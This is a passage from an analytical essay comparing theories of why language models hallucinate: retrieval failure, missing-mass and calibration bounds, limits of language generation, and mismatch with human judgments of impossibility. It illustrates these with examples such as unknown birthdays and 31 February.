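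The model can also misuse text that the system finds. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The search returns an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* and has no capital, but the model still answers "Freedstadt".

Real systems often make errors after retrieval. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions in several steps, 64.5% of failures came after it had found and ranked its material. Some of these were only mismatches in date formats or abbreviations, but others were wrong conclusions from the text. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that even when the passages contained enough to answer, models usually hallucinated more often than they abstained. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*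 (2026), retrieving more passages made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

A defender of the external version can treat misreading as a failure in the last stage of retrieval. But then almost any wrong answer about a document counts as failed retrieval, including the summary in which TechCorp beat expectations. If retrieval ends once the right passage is in the prompt, the account is more specific, but it doesn't cover most of the failures in *TaSR-RAG*.

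### One word for different failures

Some researchers respond that ignorance and failed recall are different faults and need different names. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) call both "hallucination" but label ignorance HK− (the model doesn't hold the right answer in its weights) and failed recall HK+ (it holds the answer but still answers wrongly). They argue that developers can reduce hallucination more effectively by treating the two separately. Calderon and colleagues also propose separate remedies, with more data or a larger model for missing facts and better post-training or more reasoning before the answer for failed recall.

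*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes "semantic illusions" from "confabulations". A semantic illusion is a wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same question, or an equivalent one, without further training. A confabulation is an answer that fills a gap where the memory is absent or inaccessible. Simhi and colleagues draw the line differently. If a fact is in the weights but no question can bring it out, a wrong answer about it would be HK+ on their scheme but a confabulation on this one. Farquhar and colleagues also use "confabulation" in a different sense, which requires the wrong answer to change from one try to the next.

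Search errors raise a similar dispute, as with Google's AI overview of the non-existent film *Encanto 2*. An engineer would fix the search, not the model, but someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one caused the error.

### Predictions about cues, documents and rare facts

The external version predicts that a model will answer correctly the questions it got wrong once the right document is in the prompt. If the model still answers wrongly, the error came from reading or reasoning rather than from the search.

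The internal version predicts that a model will recover lost facts without receiving any new document that states them. Restoring the context in which it learned the fact should help, as should rephrasing or reversing the question. Offering a list of answers should also help, because recognition (picking out an answer when it is shown) is usually easier than recall (producing it unaided). With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so only success above that rate counts as recovery. Letting the model reason first should help too, though reasoning can produce an answer that the model never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using facts that take only one step to state.

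Errors should also cluster on facts that are stored but rarely used. Testing this requires comparing facts that the model has demonstrably stored, because a model that had never learned the obscure facts would also have a high error rate on them. Calderon and colleagues made that comparison and found that obscure facts were only slightly less likely to be encoded than popular ones, but much harder to recall.

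To check whether DeepSeek-V3 has stored Kalai's birthday, a tester could give it the opening of a biography that stops just before the date. If the model repeatedly completed the date correctly, it would almost certainly have stored it. Repeated failure would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since a different prompt might have worked.

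## The view that hallucination is probability placed outside the facts

If DeepSeek-V3 never saw Kalai's date of birth, it had nothing to retrieve, but it still had to divide its probability among possible answers. The support account defines hallucination as the probability a model gives to statements outside the support of the true distribution. Several theorems set lower bounds on that probability for base models.

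Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first of these in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café on Tuesday after reading good reviews. A phone keyboard that predicts such sentences well is useful, because people often type "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always produce false ones, because the lunches it could describe vastly outnumber the ones people ate. Training optimizes a base model to predict such sentences, and people then use it to generate them.

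### Facts as whatever the source can produce

The framework treats a source of documents, such as Wikipedia, as a probability distribution over statements. The training data consists of *n* independent random draws from this distribution. A fact is any statement the source has some chance of producing, and the set of these statements is called the distribution's support. All other statements are hallucinations, and the hallucination rate is the total probability the model gives them.

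Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that this leaves the framework with no separate notion of truth. If the source is Wikipedia, a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact, and an accurate sentence that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid the first problem by assuming that the source contains no errors. They also assume an unchanging world, at most one fact per document and no prompt, so the model generates a document from nothing. They chose these easy conditions to show that hallucination would occur even under them.

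Kalai and Vempala count statements by meaning, so all wordings of a claim share one probability. That probability is how often the model generates the claim, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. If one document in a million states Kalai's birthday, a model that copies the source perfectly gives that statement a probability of one in a million, even though the statement is certainly true.

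### Estimating what the training data lacks

The missing mass is the share of the true distribution that lies on statements absent from the training data. Nobody can observe it directly, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates it from the training data. The estimate is the share of training statements that occur exactly once, called singletons (Kalai and Vempala call them "monofacts"). This works because a statement removed at random is absent from the remaining data only if it was a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore how often a statement drawn from the source would have been new to a dataset one statement smaller.

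Suppose the training data has 10,000 statements about birthdays, and 2,000 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The other 8,000 are repeated mentions of better-known people, such as Einstein. The single mentions make up 20% of the statements, so about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people missing from the data. A calibrated model should invent birthdays at about that rate.

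The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the 8,000 repeated mentions concern only 500 people, the singletons are 2,000 of the 2,500 people in the data. The model has seen the singletons' dates and may reproduce every one correctly, so the singletons aren't the hallucinations. Their number only indicates how many other people are missing from the data. So if Kalai's birthday appeared in DeepSeek-V3's training data even once, missing mass doesn't explain why the model got it wrong.

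### Calibration and the bound

A model could avoid inventing anything by reciting its training data, but calibration as Kalai and Vempala define it rules this out. They compare how often the model generates statements with how often the source does, whereas ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. They group all statements to which the model gives the same probability, and call the model calibrated if its total probability for each group equals the source's.

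For example, suppose that 365 in every 10 million of the source's statements give a certain person's birthday, always correctly, but none of them are in the training data. A model that gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1 in 10 million has the right total for the group, so it is calibrated on that group even though 364 of the dates are false. A model that only reproduces its training data is not calibrated, because it gives no probability to unseen statements, which make up 20% of the source in the birthday example. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability, from 0 to 1, that would have to move to make each group's total match the source's and to spread the probability evenly within each group.

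The bound also needs assumptions about the facts:

- Sparsity means that there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- Regular facts means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.
- Regular probabilities means that, given the training data, every unseen statement has the same expected frequency in the source.

Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

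hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − √(6 ln 600 ÷ *n*).

The proof follows the reasoning about birthdays. Calibration leads the model to give unseen statements about as much probability as the source does. Regularity means the training data can't show which of these statements are true, and sparsity means nearly all of them are false.

With 10,000 training statements, the last term is about 6 percentage points, so a singleton share of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of about 14% before the other two terms are subtracted. The ratio of facts to falsehoods is tiny for lunches, but for birthdays it is 1 to 364. Multiplying that by 300 gives 0.82, and subtracting it leaves no guarantee. The 20% is still a good estimate of a calibrated model's hallucination rate, but this version of the theorem doesn't prove it for birthdays.

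The bound can't be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that, in this example, outputs a random training fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement the rest of the time. It is a useless language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues replaced this theorem in 2025 with a more general one, which links generating statements to the simpler task of judging them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the source and half are errors picked evenly from all plausible errors. The language model can take this test as a classifier. If there are *E* possible errors, it labels a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, and invalid otherwise. The theorem is

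generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid statements ÷ errors) − δ,

where δ is the gap between the model's total probability for statements above the threshold and the source's total for the same statements.

The proof deals separately with the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose it accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, so it adds this much to the classification error. But the classifier accepted it because the model generates it with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as much.
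2. Suppose it rejects valid statements that together make up a share *q* of the source. They are half as common in the test, so they add *q*/2 to the classification error. If δ is small, the model also gives a total of about *q* to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can take up only a little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest, nearly *q*, falls on errors.

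Either way, the generation error is about twice the classification error or more.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in a base model because training tends to find easy improvements, such as scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. Nakkiran and colleagues expect good calibration for much the same reason. A small δ requires much less than full calibration, since the totals have to match at only one threshold.

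The version of the theorem for birthdays covers prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. When the person is missing from the training data, the classifier can't tell the right date from a wrong one and is wrong half the time. If 20% of the questions concern such people, this adds 10 percentage points to its error rate and therefore about 20 to the model's. The correction for sparsity is now only 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The correction for sampling is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. At 10,000 examples this is 0.90, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At 100 million it is about 0.015, and a singleton share of 20% guarantees that a calibrated model gives wrong dates at least about 18% of the time.

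The new theorem also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the earlier "She" or "He" is outside those two words. If both are equally common, the model errs at least half the time, however much data it was trained on. A request to decrypt a securely encrypted message also produces errors, because no efficient method can find the right answer.

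This generality weakens the support account. A researcher can now specify any set of errors in advance, so truth no longer depends on what the source produces. Missing facts become one of several reasons a model might put probability on errors.

### Innovation

Neither theorem settles whether a developer could prevent hallucination by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava answer this question within the original framework. They use a simpler quantity, innovation, which is the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data.

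Hallucination requires innovation, because the training data contains only facts. The converse, that innovation almost certainly means hallucination, depends on sparsity and regular facts. If the source contains at most a million facts and the training data lacks a trillion plausible statements, any particular unseen statement has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. A model that gives probability to even one of them is therefore almost certain to be hallucinating.

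This result alone is of little use for understanding real models, because they typically give every possible string some probability above zero. Das and Srivastava's first bound on the rate is more informative. With the same numbers, it gives a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's innovation falls on falsehoods. So if a model makes new statements 30% of the time, practically all of those statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

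Their other bounds are weaker than they may sound. Das and Srivastava also link missing mass to hallucination without assuming regular probabilities, but the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is then divided by the number of facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, a calibrated model is guaranteed to hallucinate in at least about one in five million outputs.

Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation closely tracked hallucination. But the person and four language models that judged hallucination were asked only whether each text could be a review. The trained models predict each word from the previous one to six words and often produce garbled text, so the experiment is mostly evidence that their new sentences were incoherent. It doesn't show that a fluent model's new sentences are false.

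### Breadth against validity

A separate line of research finds a similar conflict without assuming any probabilities. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan devised a game in which an adversary secretly chooses a "language" (an infinite set of valid strings) from a known list of candidates. The adversary reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, and after each one a generator must produce a new string. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings are valid. Earlier work had shown that a learner often can't identify the language from examples like these. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the generator can still succeed for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

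Their generator does this by narrowing its output, possibly to a small part of the language. Suppose one candidate language is the set of all whole numbers, and each of the others contains every even number but only the odd numbers up to some limit. A generator that produces only even numbers is always right. To cover all the whole numbers, it would have to produce odd numbers larger than any it has seen, and no list of valid examples can rule out a limit just below those numbers.

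Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that most lists of candidates have this problem. No generator from a large class, including models that predict the next token, can both avoid invalid strings and cover all the valid ones it hasn't seen. A model can avoid hallucinating by giving up coverage, for example by only ever outputting "I am a language model". The conflict disappears if the generator also sees examples labelled invalid. In the number game, being told that 101 is invalid would reveal the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training may help for the same reason.

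A generator may be able to produce valid output without losing much breadth overall. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) showed that a generator can become reliably valid and still produce a positive share of the language. They later raised the guaranteed share to one half, which is the most any generator can guarantee, since the adversary can name the other half first. But a generator with a good overall share can still leave large gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), they required good coverage in every large region of the language, such as a topic or style, and found that for some lists of candidates the best possible guarantee is zero.

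In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator make errors forever, at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found a collection of languages that a generator can handle with errors at that rate but not at any lower one. These collections are uncountable, meaning their languages can't all be put in a numbered list. None of this work predicts how often a real chatbot will hallucinate, because it allows the adversary to be as unhelpful as possible and gives the generator unlimited time. It does show that the conflict between reach and accuracy doesn't depend on calibration or on how a model is built.

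### When unseen statements differ

The Kalai-Vempala bound depends most on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Even birthdays don't quite satisfy it. Once the data gives someone's birthday, the other 364 dates for that person are certainly false, while each date for a missing person has a 1 in 365 chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala therefore relax the assumption, requiring only that no unseen statement be more than *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. The sparsity correction then grows by a factor of *r*. If the data covers half of all the people, *r* is about 2 for birthdays, which weakens the bound only slightly when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts.

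Facts that a model can infer weaken the bound much more. Suppose someone eats the same lunch at the same café every day, and the training data records 300 of those lunches. A statement reporting the next lunch is not in the data but is almost certainly true. One such statement makes *r* at least as large as the ratio of falsehoods to facts. The correction then exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same happens to Das and Srivastava's bounds. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that predictable eaters make *r* "prohibitively large", and that a model may learn their habits and hallucinate less.

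Their solution is to apply the theorem only to arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern. This excludes facts like 17 < 124,398, which a model can state correctly even if nobody has written it down. The restriction is reasonable, but it requires separating arbitrary facts from inferable ones, and many facts are a bit of both. A person's birthday is arbitrary, for example, but a model can infer it if the data includes their twin's birthday. The more a model can infer, the less its rate of new statements indicates about its rate of false ones.

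Calibration is also difficult to check. Kalai and Vempala concede that their version of calibration, which groups statements by meaning, is intractable to compute for many models. They cite GPT-4's loss of calibration in post-training as consistent with their theory, but that measurement used multiple-choice questions and ordinary calibration. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know", would never hallucinate, though it wouldn't be a calibrated model of text.

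### What the singleton share should predict

The support account predicts that base models will invent more about kinds of facts with a higher singleton share. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. They trained the models on sets of 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts were repeated. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50%. A calibrated model would have reached nearly 100%, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it from the singleton share. The prediction was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the singleton share alone overstated its size.

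Miao and Kearns also increased miscalibration on purpose. They trained T5-small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies with a singleton share of about 28%, and late in training they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell by about 40%. The theory allows this fall but doesn't predict it, because it only sets a lower bound on hallucination. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

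More training data should help only if it repeats facts that would otherwise be rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the dataset grows. Search should help by giving the model more statements to use. Hints shouldn't help with facts that were never in the data, and this is the clearest difference from the internal version of the retrieval account. Like the guessing explanation, this account predicts that wrong dates for a person missing from the data will vary between tries. However, the theorem covers only base models, so DeepSeek-V3's three answers don't test it directly.

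Of the three usual examples of hallucination, missing mass explains only the birthday. Invented citations are harder to explain because most papers appear many times online, on their authors' CVs and in several indexes, so their missing mass should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent citations, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many references. They also see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because the model could check its output against the text. By the same reasoning, there is no statistical reason for an agent that can see a web page to invent a button on it.

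The account also does not distinguish an ordinary wrong answer from an absurd one. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsensical statements out of their main analysis, but their theorem still holds if nonsense counts as an error. In that case, putting 1% probability on 31 February adds as much to the hallucination rate as putting 1% on a possible but wrong date, such as 3 July.

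## The view that hallucination is a mismatch with human ideas of what is impossible

The human-impossibility account separates absurd answers from ordinary wrong ones. It defines hallucination as assigning probability to things people would rule out. Giving Kalai's birthday as 31 February therefore counts as a hallucination, but wrongly giving it as 3 July doesn't if the person judging the answer doesn't know Kalai.

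This view fits some uses of the word. Caulfield, quoted by Willison, recalls that "hallucination" first described a "very weird, mostly non-humanlike behavior". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2023), describes models as "dream machines" that do the same thing all the time. In his view, people call the result a hallucination only when they judge it to be factually wrong, so the label reflects a human judgment and not a separate process in the model.

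The strongest form of this view combines a theorem about contradictions, an argument that a model of text isn't a model of correctness, an analysis of answers in terms of possible worlds, and a description of models as simulators. No single text sets out the whole view. The people who developed these ideas had other aims, and none of them defends the combination.

### Contradictions and negation

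Contradictions are the clearest case of something people consider impossible. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) uses the term "strong hallucination" for a response that can't be true whatever the facts are, because it rests on a mistake in logic. In one example, Asher and Bhar gave Llama 2, a small open model, the premise "A young girl rides her bike" and the hypothesis "This little girl is riding her bike". They told it to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis couldn't be false when the premise was true. The model concluded that the hypothesis couldn't be false but then answered "neutral", which contradicts that conclusion regardless of the facts.

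The formal definition compares a model with an ideal reasoner that assigns probabilities to claims, so every wording of a claim gets the same probability. The reasoner gives logical truths a probability of 1 and contradictions 0, and its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. A model strongly hallucinates when its probability for something differs significantly from what would be right in any possible world.

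String probabilities can't follow these rules. Suppose a model gives "Paris is the capital of France" a 2% chance of being its next sentence and "Paris is not the capital of France" a 0.01% chance. These add up to 2.01%, not 100%, because many other sentences could come next. Asher and Bhar conclude that every language model of this kind must strongly hallucinate.

The theorem demonstrates well that the probability of a string isn't the probability of a claim, but it shows less about hallucination than that conclusion suggests. The model in the example gives the truth 200 times the probability of its negation, and would still count as strongly hallucinating. Because the definition counts every model as hallucinating all the time, it can't distinguish the bicycle answer from a correct one.

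Asher and Bhar also argue that a model will eventually make a logical error if its chain of reasoning is long enough. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. But their proof relies on the probability of the whole string, which falls as the chain gets longer even if every step is valid, because there are usually several valid ways to continue. A model can also go back and correct an error.

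Their remedy is to calculate the probabilities of negated claims from those of positive ones. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris 80% of the time, Toulouse 15% and Marseille 5%. The claim that the capital is not Paris then gets a probability of 20%, the claim that it is not Toulouse gets 85%, and the claim that it is not Marseille gets 95%. These add up to 200%, which is possible because several of the claims can be true together, whereas the probabilities of strings competing to come next can't total more than 100%.

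Older models handled negation badly. Asher and Bhar tested BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which fill in blanks in a text. Both models filled in "school" when the sentence described where a teacher is most likely teaching, and again when it described where a teacher is *not* most likely teaching. In 2,926 such pairs, RoBERTa gave the same answer to both versions 1,038 times and BERT 970 times. Yet after extra training on question answering, these models made no mistakes on yes-or-no questions about contexts such as "there was no red car". Asher and Bhar suggest that this format helps because "yes" and "no" are the only options, so their probabilities must add up to 1. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are much larger.

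### A model of text is not a model of correctness

Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, explains some hallucinations by the difference between text and claims. The events in a language model's probability distribution are strings, but a user wants the probability of a different event, that the answer is correct. Lu calls this an "event-space mismatch".

In Lu's example, a manufacturer's support agent for a smart thermostat recommends a fix such as "replace the C-wire" and gives a confidence score derived from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. Customers take the score as the chance that the fix is right. But that chance depends on the actual fault, the sensor logs and the service rules, and a model of text alone doesn't provide it. Unless developers build a larger model that includes these things, a high string probability may have nothing to do with whether the fix is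 correct.

Bouyamourn (2023) makes a similar argument in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*. If two worlds had identical training text but different winners of the 2020 US presidential election, training would produce the same model in both. If that model's most probable sentence named a winner, the sentence would be false in at least one of them. Training only on true sentences doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still generate sentences that don't mean the same as any it was trained on.

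This shows that training on text can't guarantee truth, but text still carries information about what is true. If the election had gone the other way, newspapers would have printed different articles, and the model would have been different too. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that base models are often well calibrated when researchers group answers by meaning, which suggests that models learn a good deal about correctness from text. This is compatible with Lu's claim, which is only that such a match needs its own evidence. Lu also doesn't present the mismatch as the only cause of hallucination.

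The argument matters to the human-impossibility account because people call events impossible, rather than strings of text. Someone who knows how the calendar works can rule out 31 February, but a model of text learns how often those words appear together, as they do, for example, in jokes and software error messages.

### Possible worlds

Philosophers often analyse possibility by means of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one of them. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, use this idea to compare people's answers with those of models. For a person with a given question and background knowledge, they define two sets:

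- The human set contains every claim that an idealised person could draw from consulting reliable content.
- The model set contains every claim that a reader could take from the model's possible outputs.

The model hallucinates if its set contains any claim that the human set lacks. Suppose Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the human set contains light, carbon dioxide and water. An answer of "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but not a hallucination. An answer that includes soil is a hallucination. A refusal gives the empty set, so a model that declines to answer never hallucinates.

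On this view, whether a claim is a hallucination depends on whether it is warranted, not whether it is true. Floridi and colleagues discuss a support chatbot for the payments company Klarna that answered a question about writing Python code. The advice was correct, but they count it as a failure because nothing in Klarna's customer-service material supported it. Conversely, a false claim isn't a hallucination if the content a person would consult contains the same mistake.

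This definition is stricter than one based on what humans consider impossible. Claims missing from the human set include both those the evidence rules out and those it leaves open. If Alice's sources don't mention somebody's birthday, they neither support nor exclude 3 July. Bouyamourn's proposed remedy, evidential closure, is strict in the same way because it allows a model to output only claims that mean the same as something it has evidence for.

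A popular picture of base models as simulators also uses possible worlds. On this picture, a prompt gives clues about the kind of situation the text comes from, and the model continues the text as if it had picked one of the many worlds that fit those clues. The statement that Kalai was born on 3 July would be true in some of those worlds. The human-impossibility account can add that a hallucination comes from a world that people would have ruled out.

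In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023), Stuart Armstrong objected to the simulator picture. He had ChatGPT review films that don't exist, in the voices of characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating those characters, they should have admitted that they had never heard of the films, but ChatGPT wrote the reviews anyway. Armstrong thinks that predicting the next token explains this better. People online who haven't seen a film rarely post to say so, so most of the replies in the training data come from people who have.

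One reader replied that the model could be simulating Spock in a world where the film is real. This defends the picture but makes it less useful, because almost any invention is true in some world. To call the review a hallucination, someone has to decide which world the user had in mind. Floridi and colleagues' cautious rule for ambiguous prompts is to state only what would be warranted for everyone who might have typed those words. Under that rule, a response to the Spock prompt could include very little about the film.

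### Why no token gets a probability of zero

Floridi and colleagues' basic framework records which outputs a model could produce, not how often it produces them. A model with even a one-in-a-billion chance of producing "soil" would therefore count as hallucinating about photosynthesis. This is a serious problem for any account that requires impossible claims to have zero probability, because the last step of a standard language model never assigns zero.

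That step is called the softmax. The model gives each token *i* a score *s*, which can be any positive or negative number, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*).

The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, unless the probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A token whose score is 20 below another's is about two billionths as probable, but still possible. So every string is possible too, including "Paris is and is not the capital of France".

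Training encourages this hedging because the penalty for a token that appears in the training text grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a model's probabilities as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary. If the even part makes up 1% of the mixture and there are 50,000 tokens, each token has a probability of at least about two in ten million, however absurd it would be.

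Sampling programs can restore the zeros by keeping some tokens and giving every other token a probability of exactly zero. Top-p is one method, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes several others. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, min-p keeps those with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and epsilon sampling keeps those above a fixed probability. Hewitt and colleagues see this truncation as an attempt to recover the support of the true distribution of text, meaning the words that could have come next in human writing.

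The tokens that truncation sets to zero differ from the ones people consider impossible. In a document that begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p sampling with a threshold of 95% removes every other continuation, including "Duck". Truncation can also keep bad tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows that, under certain assumptions about a model's errors, a threshold can guarantee that the tokens it keeps are possible in real text. But if the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. Truncation also works one token at a time, so it can miss an impossible combination of ordinary phrases, such as "born in 1950" and "died in 1940" for the same person.

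The account must therefore treat "impossible" either as a probability below some threshold or as something the model represents separately. A threshold on string probability won't work, because long sentences are improbable even when they are true. A true sentence of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about one in a trillion. An absurd sentence of four tokens, each with a probability of 1%, is about 10,000 times more likely. A threshold would have to apply to claims, or to sentences that match in length and wording. Even with close matches, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models don't reliably give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) gives some support to the idea of a separate representation, reporting that models' internal representations reflect human judgments of how plausible events are.

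### What kind of impossibility

The account also has to specify what "impossible" means, and its verdicts depend on the definition. Logic and definitions rule out a square circle or, in the modern calendar, a birthday on 31 February. Physical laws rule out other things that people can easily imagine. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give the example of levitating a feather with one's mind. They contrast this with levitating it using the number five, which they call "inconceivable" because people can't make sense of it in any possible world.

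Evidence can also rule out something that logic and physics allow. A person who knows nothing about Kalai can't reject any of DeepSeek-V3's three answers for his birthday, but knowing only that it is in autumn is enough to reject them all. Likewise, anyone looking at a payment form without a "Submit" button can rule that button out, though many other forms have one.

The evidence-relative version is the most useful of these, because few of the errors people complain about are contradictions or breaches of physical law. It measures hallucination as the total probability that the model assigns to answers that are false in every possible world consistent with a person's evidence. That total is never exactly zero, so the account also needs a tolerance, such as one in a thousand.

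Under this version, contradicting a supplied document and inventing a button on a visible page both count as hallucinations, because anyone looking at the document or the page could rule them out. Missing mass doesn't explain these errors, but the human-impossibility account doesn't explain why the model makes them either. An invented citation is an intermediate case, since a librarian with a complete index could rule it out but most readers couldn't.

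### A birthday, a dragon and 30 February

Unknown birthdays are the hardest case for this account. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability, as a sensible stranger would. It puts no probability on a date the stranger would rule out, so by this account it doesn't hallucinate at all. But if the model states one of these dates, it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Under the support account, 99.7% of the model's probability would be hallucination, and under the confident-falsehood account, nearly every answer would be. This account therefore leaves out the errors that Kalai and colleagues mean by "plausible falsehoods". Plausible errors also tend to do more harm than absurd ones, since a reader who sees 31 February knows not to trust it.

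Giving the model more evidence doesn't help much. If the prompt adds that the person was born in September, October or November, a model that uses this information will divide its probability among 91 dates. It will have excluded every date that people with the same information would exclude, but any date it states will still be wrong about 98.9% of the time.

Fiction causes the opposite problem. A user who asks for a fantasy story may get a dragon and a talking sword. People would rule out both in real life, but nobody would call the story a hallucination. A defender of the view can reply that what matters is what is possible in the story. Liu and colleagues similarly allow the reference world to be an invented one. The dragon is then not an error, but a later chapter in which it flies over the sea may be one if the story has established that dragons can't cross water.

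Sometimes it isn't clear whether a prompt calls for invention. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes describes a prompt that announces a blog post about language models, gives only its title and then asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model describes the contents of the missing post. Barnes calls this a hallucination, but one reader would have assumed that the task was to make something up. Another reader suggested defining hallucination as making inferences that the prompt neither supports nor asks for. The second condition exempts requested fiction, such as a story about a dragon, because of what the user wanted rather than what is possible.

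Some true statements also strike people as impossible. Sweden had a 30 February in 1712, when it undid a failed calendar reform. Most people would rule out that date immediately, so an account based on their judgment would count a model's correct answer as a hallucination.

The account needs better-informed judges, but it has to specify how much they know. Fully informed judges would rule out 3 July as Kalai's birthday, along with every other false claim, so "impossible" would just mean "false". Floridi and colleagues set the level of knowledge by imagining a person who has consulted a particular body of reliable content. They acknowledge that this benchmark can still contain errors. Changing the content can also change which answers count as hallucinations.

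### What an informed person would say

The best reply to the birthday problem is that the mismatch lies in what the model outputs, not in how it spreads its probability over dates. An informed person who thinks all 365 dates are equally likely says they don't know the birthday rather than picking a date. A model may have the same uncertainty about the birthday but a very different probability of answering "3 July".

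Armstrong's point about film reviews suggests where this difference might come from. Suppose 1,000 people read a post asking what a film is like, and only the ten who have seen it reply. A model that predicted such threads perfectly would almost never produce "I haven't seen it", although 99% of the readers would say that if someone asked them directly. This mechanism is plausible for base models, but post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, so it can't be the whole explanation for chatbots.

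What an informed person would say also depends on the setting. A random date is a normal human answer in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, much like the students' guesses in the Astral Codex Ten essay, but not in reply to "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The comparison therefore has to be with people who have the same evidence and instructions as the model.

This reply brings the view closer to the confident-falsehood account, because both now count a blind guess of 3 July as a hallucination. They still disagree about other cases:

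| Answer | Original view: would people rule it out? | Revised view: would an informed person decline to assert it? | Confident falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 February | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| A wrong date, guessed | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The right date, guessed by luck | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| A wrong date from a source that is usually reliable | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

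The lucky guess and the misleading source show that the revised view differs from the confident-falsehood account. The revised view concerns whether the speaker had good enough grounds for the statement, which is separate from whether the statement was true. This makes it almost the same as Floridi and colleagues' view that hallucinations are unwarranted claims, or Bouyamourn's requirement that a model keep to its evidence.

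But the revision gives up most of what distinguished the original view. Impossibility no longer explains the birthday case, since an informed person would decline to say "3 July" because they lack evidence for it, not because they rule it out. The revised view also puts 3 July and 31 February back in the same category, although the original view's main attraction was that it separated them. A defender could still use impossibility to measure how bad a hallucination is. But the original view is too narrow to define hallucination, and the revised one defines it by a lack of warrant instead of by impossibility.

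### Predictions about absurd answers, new evidence and settings

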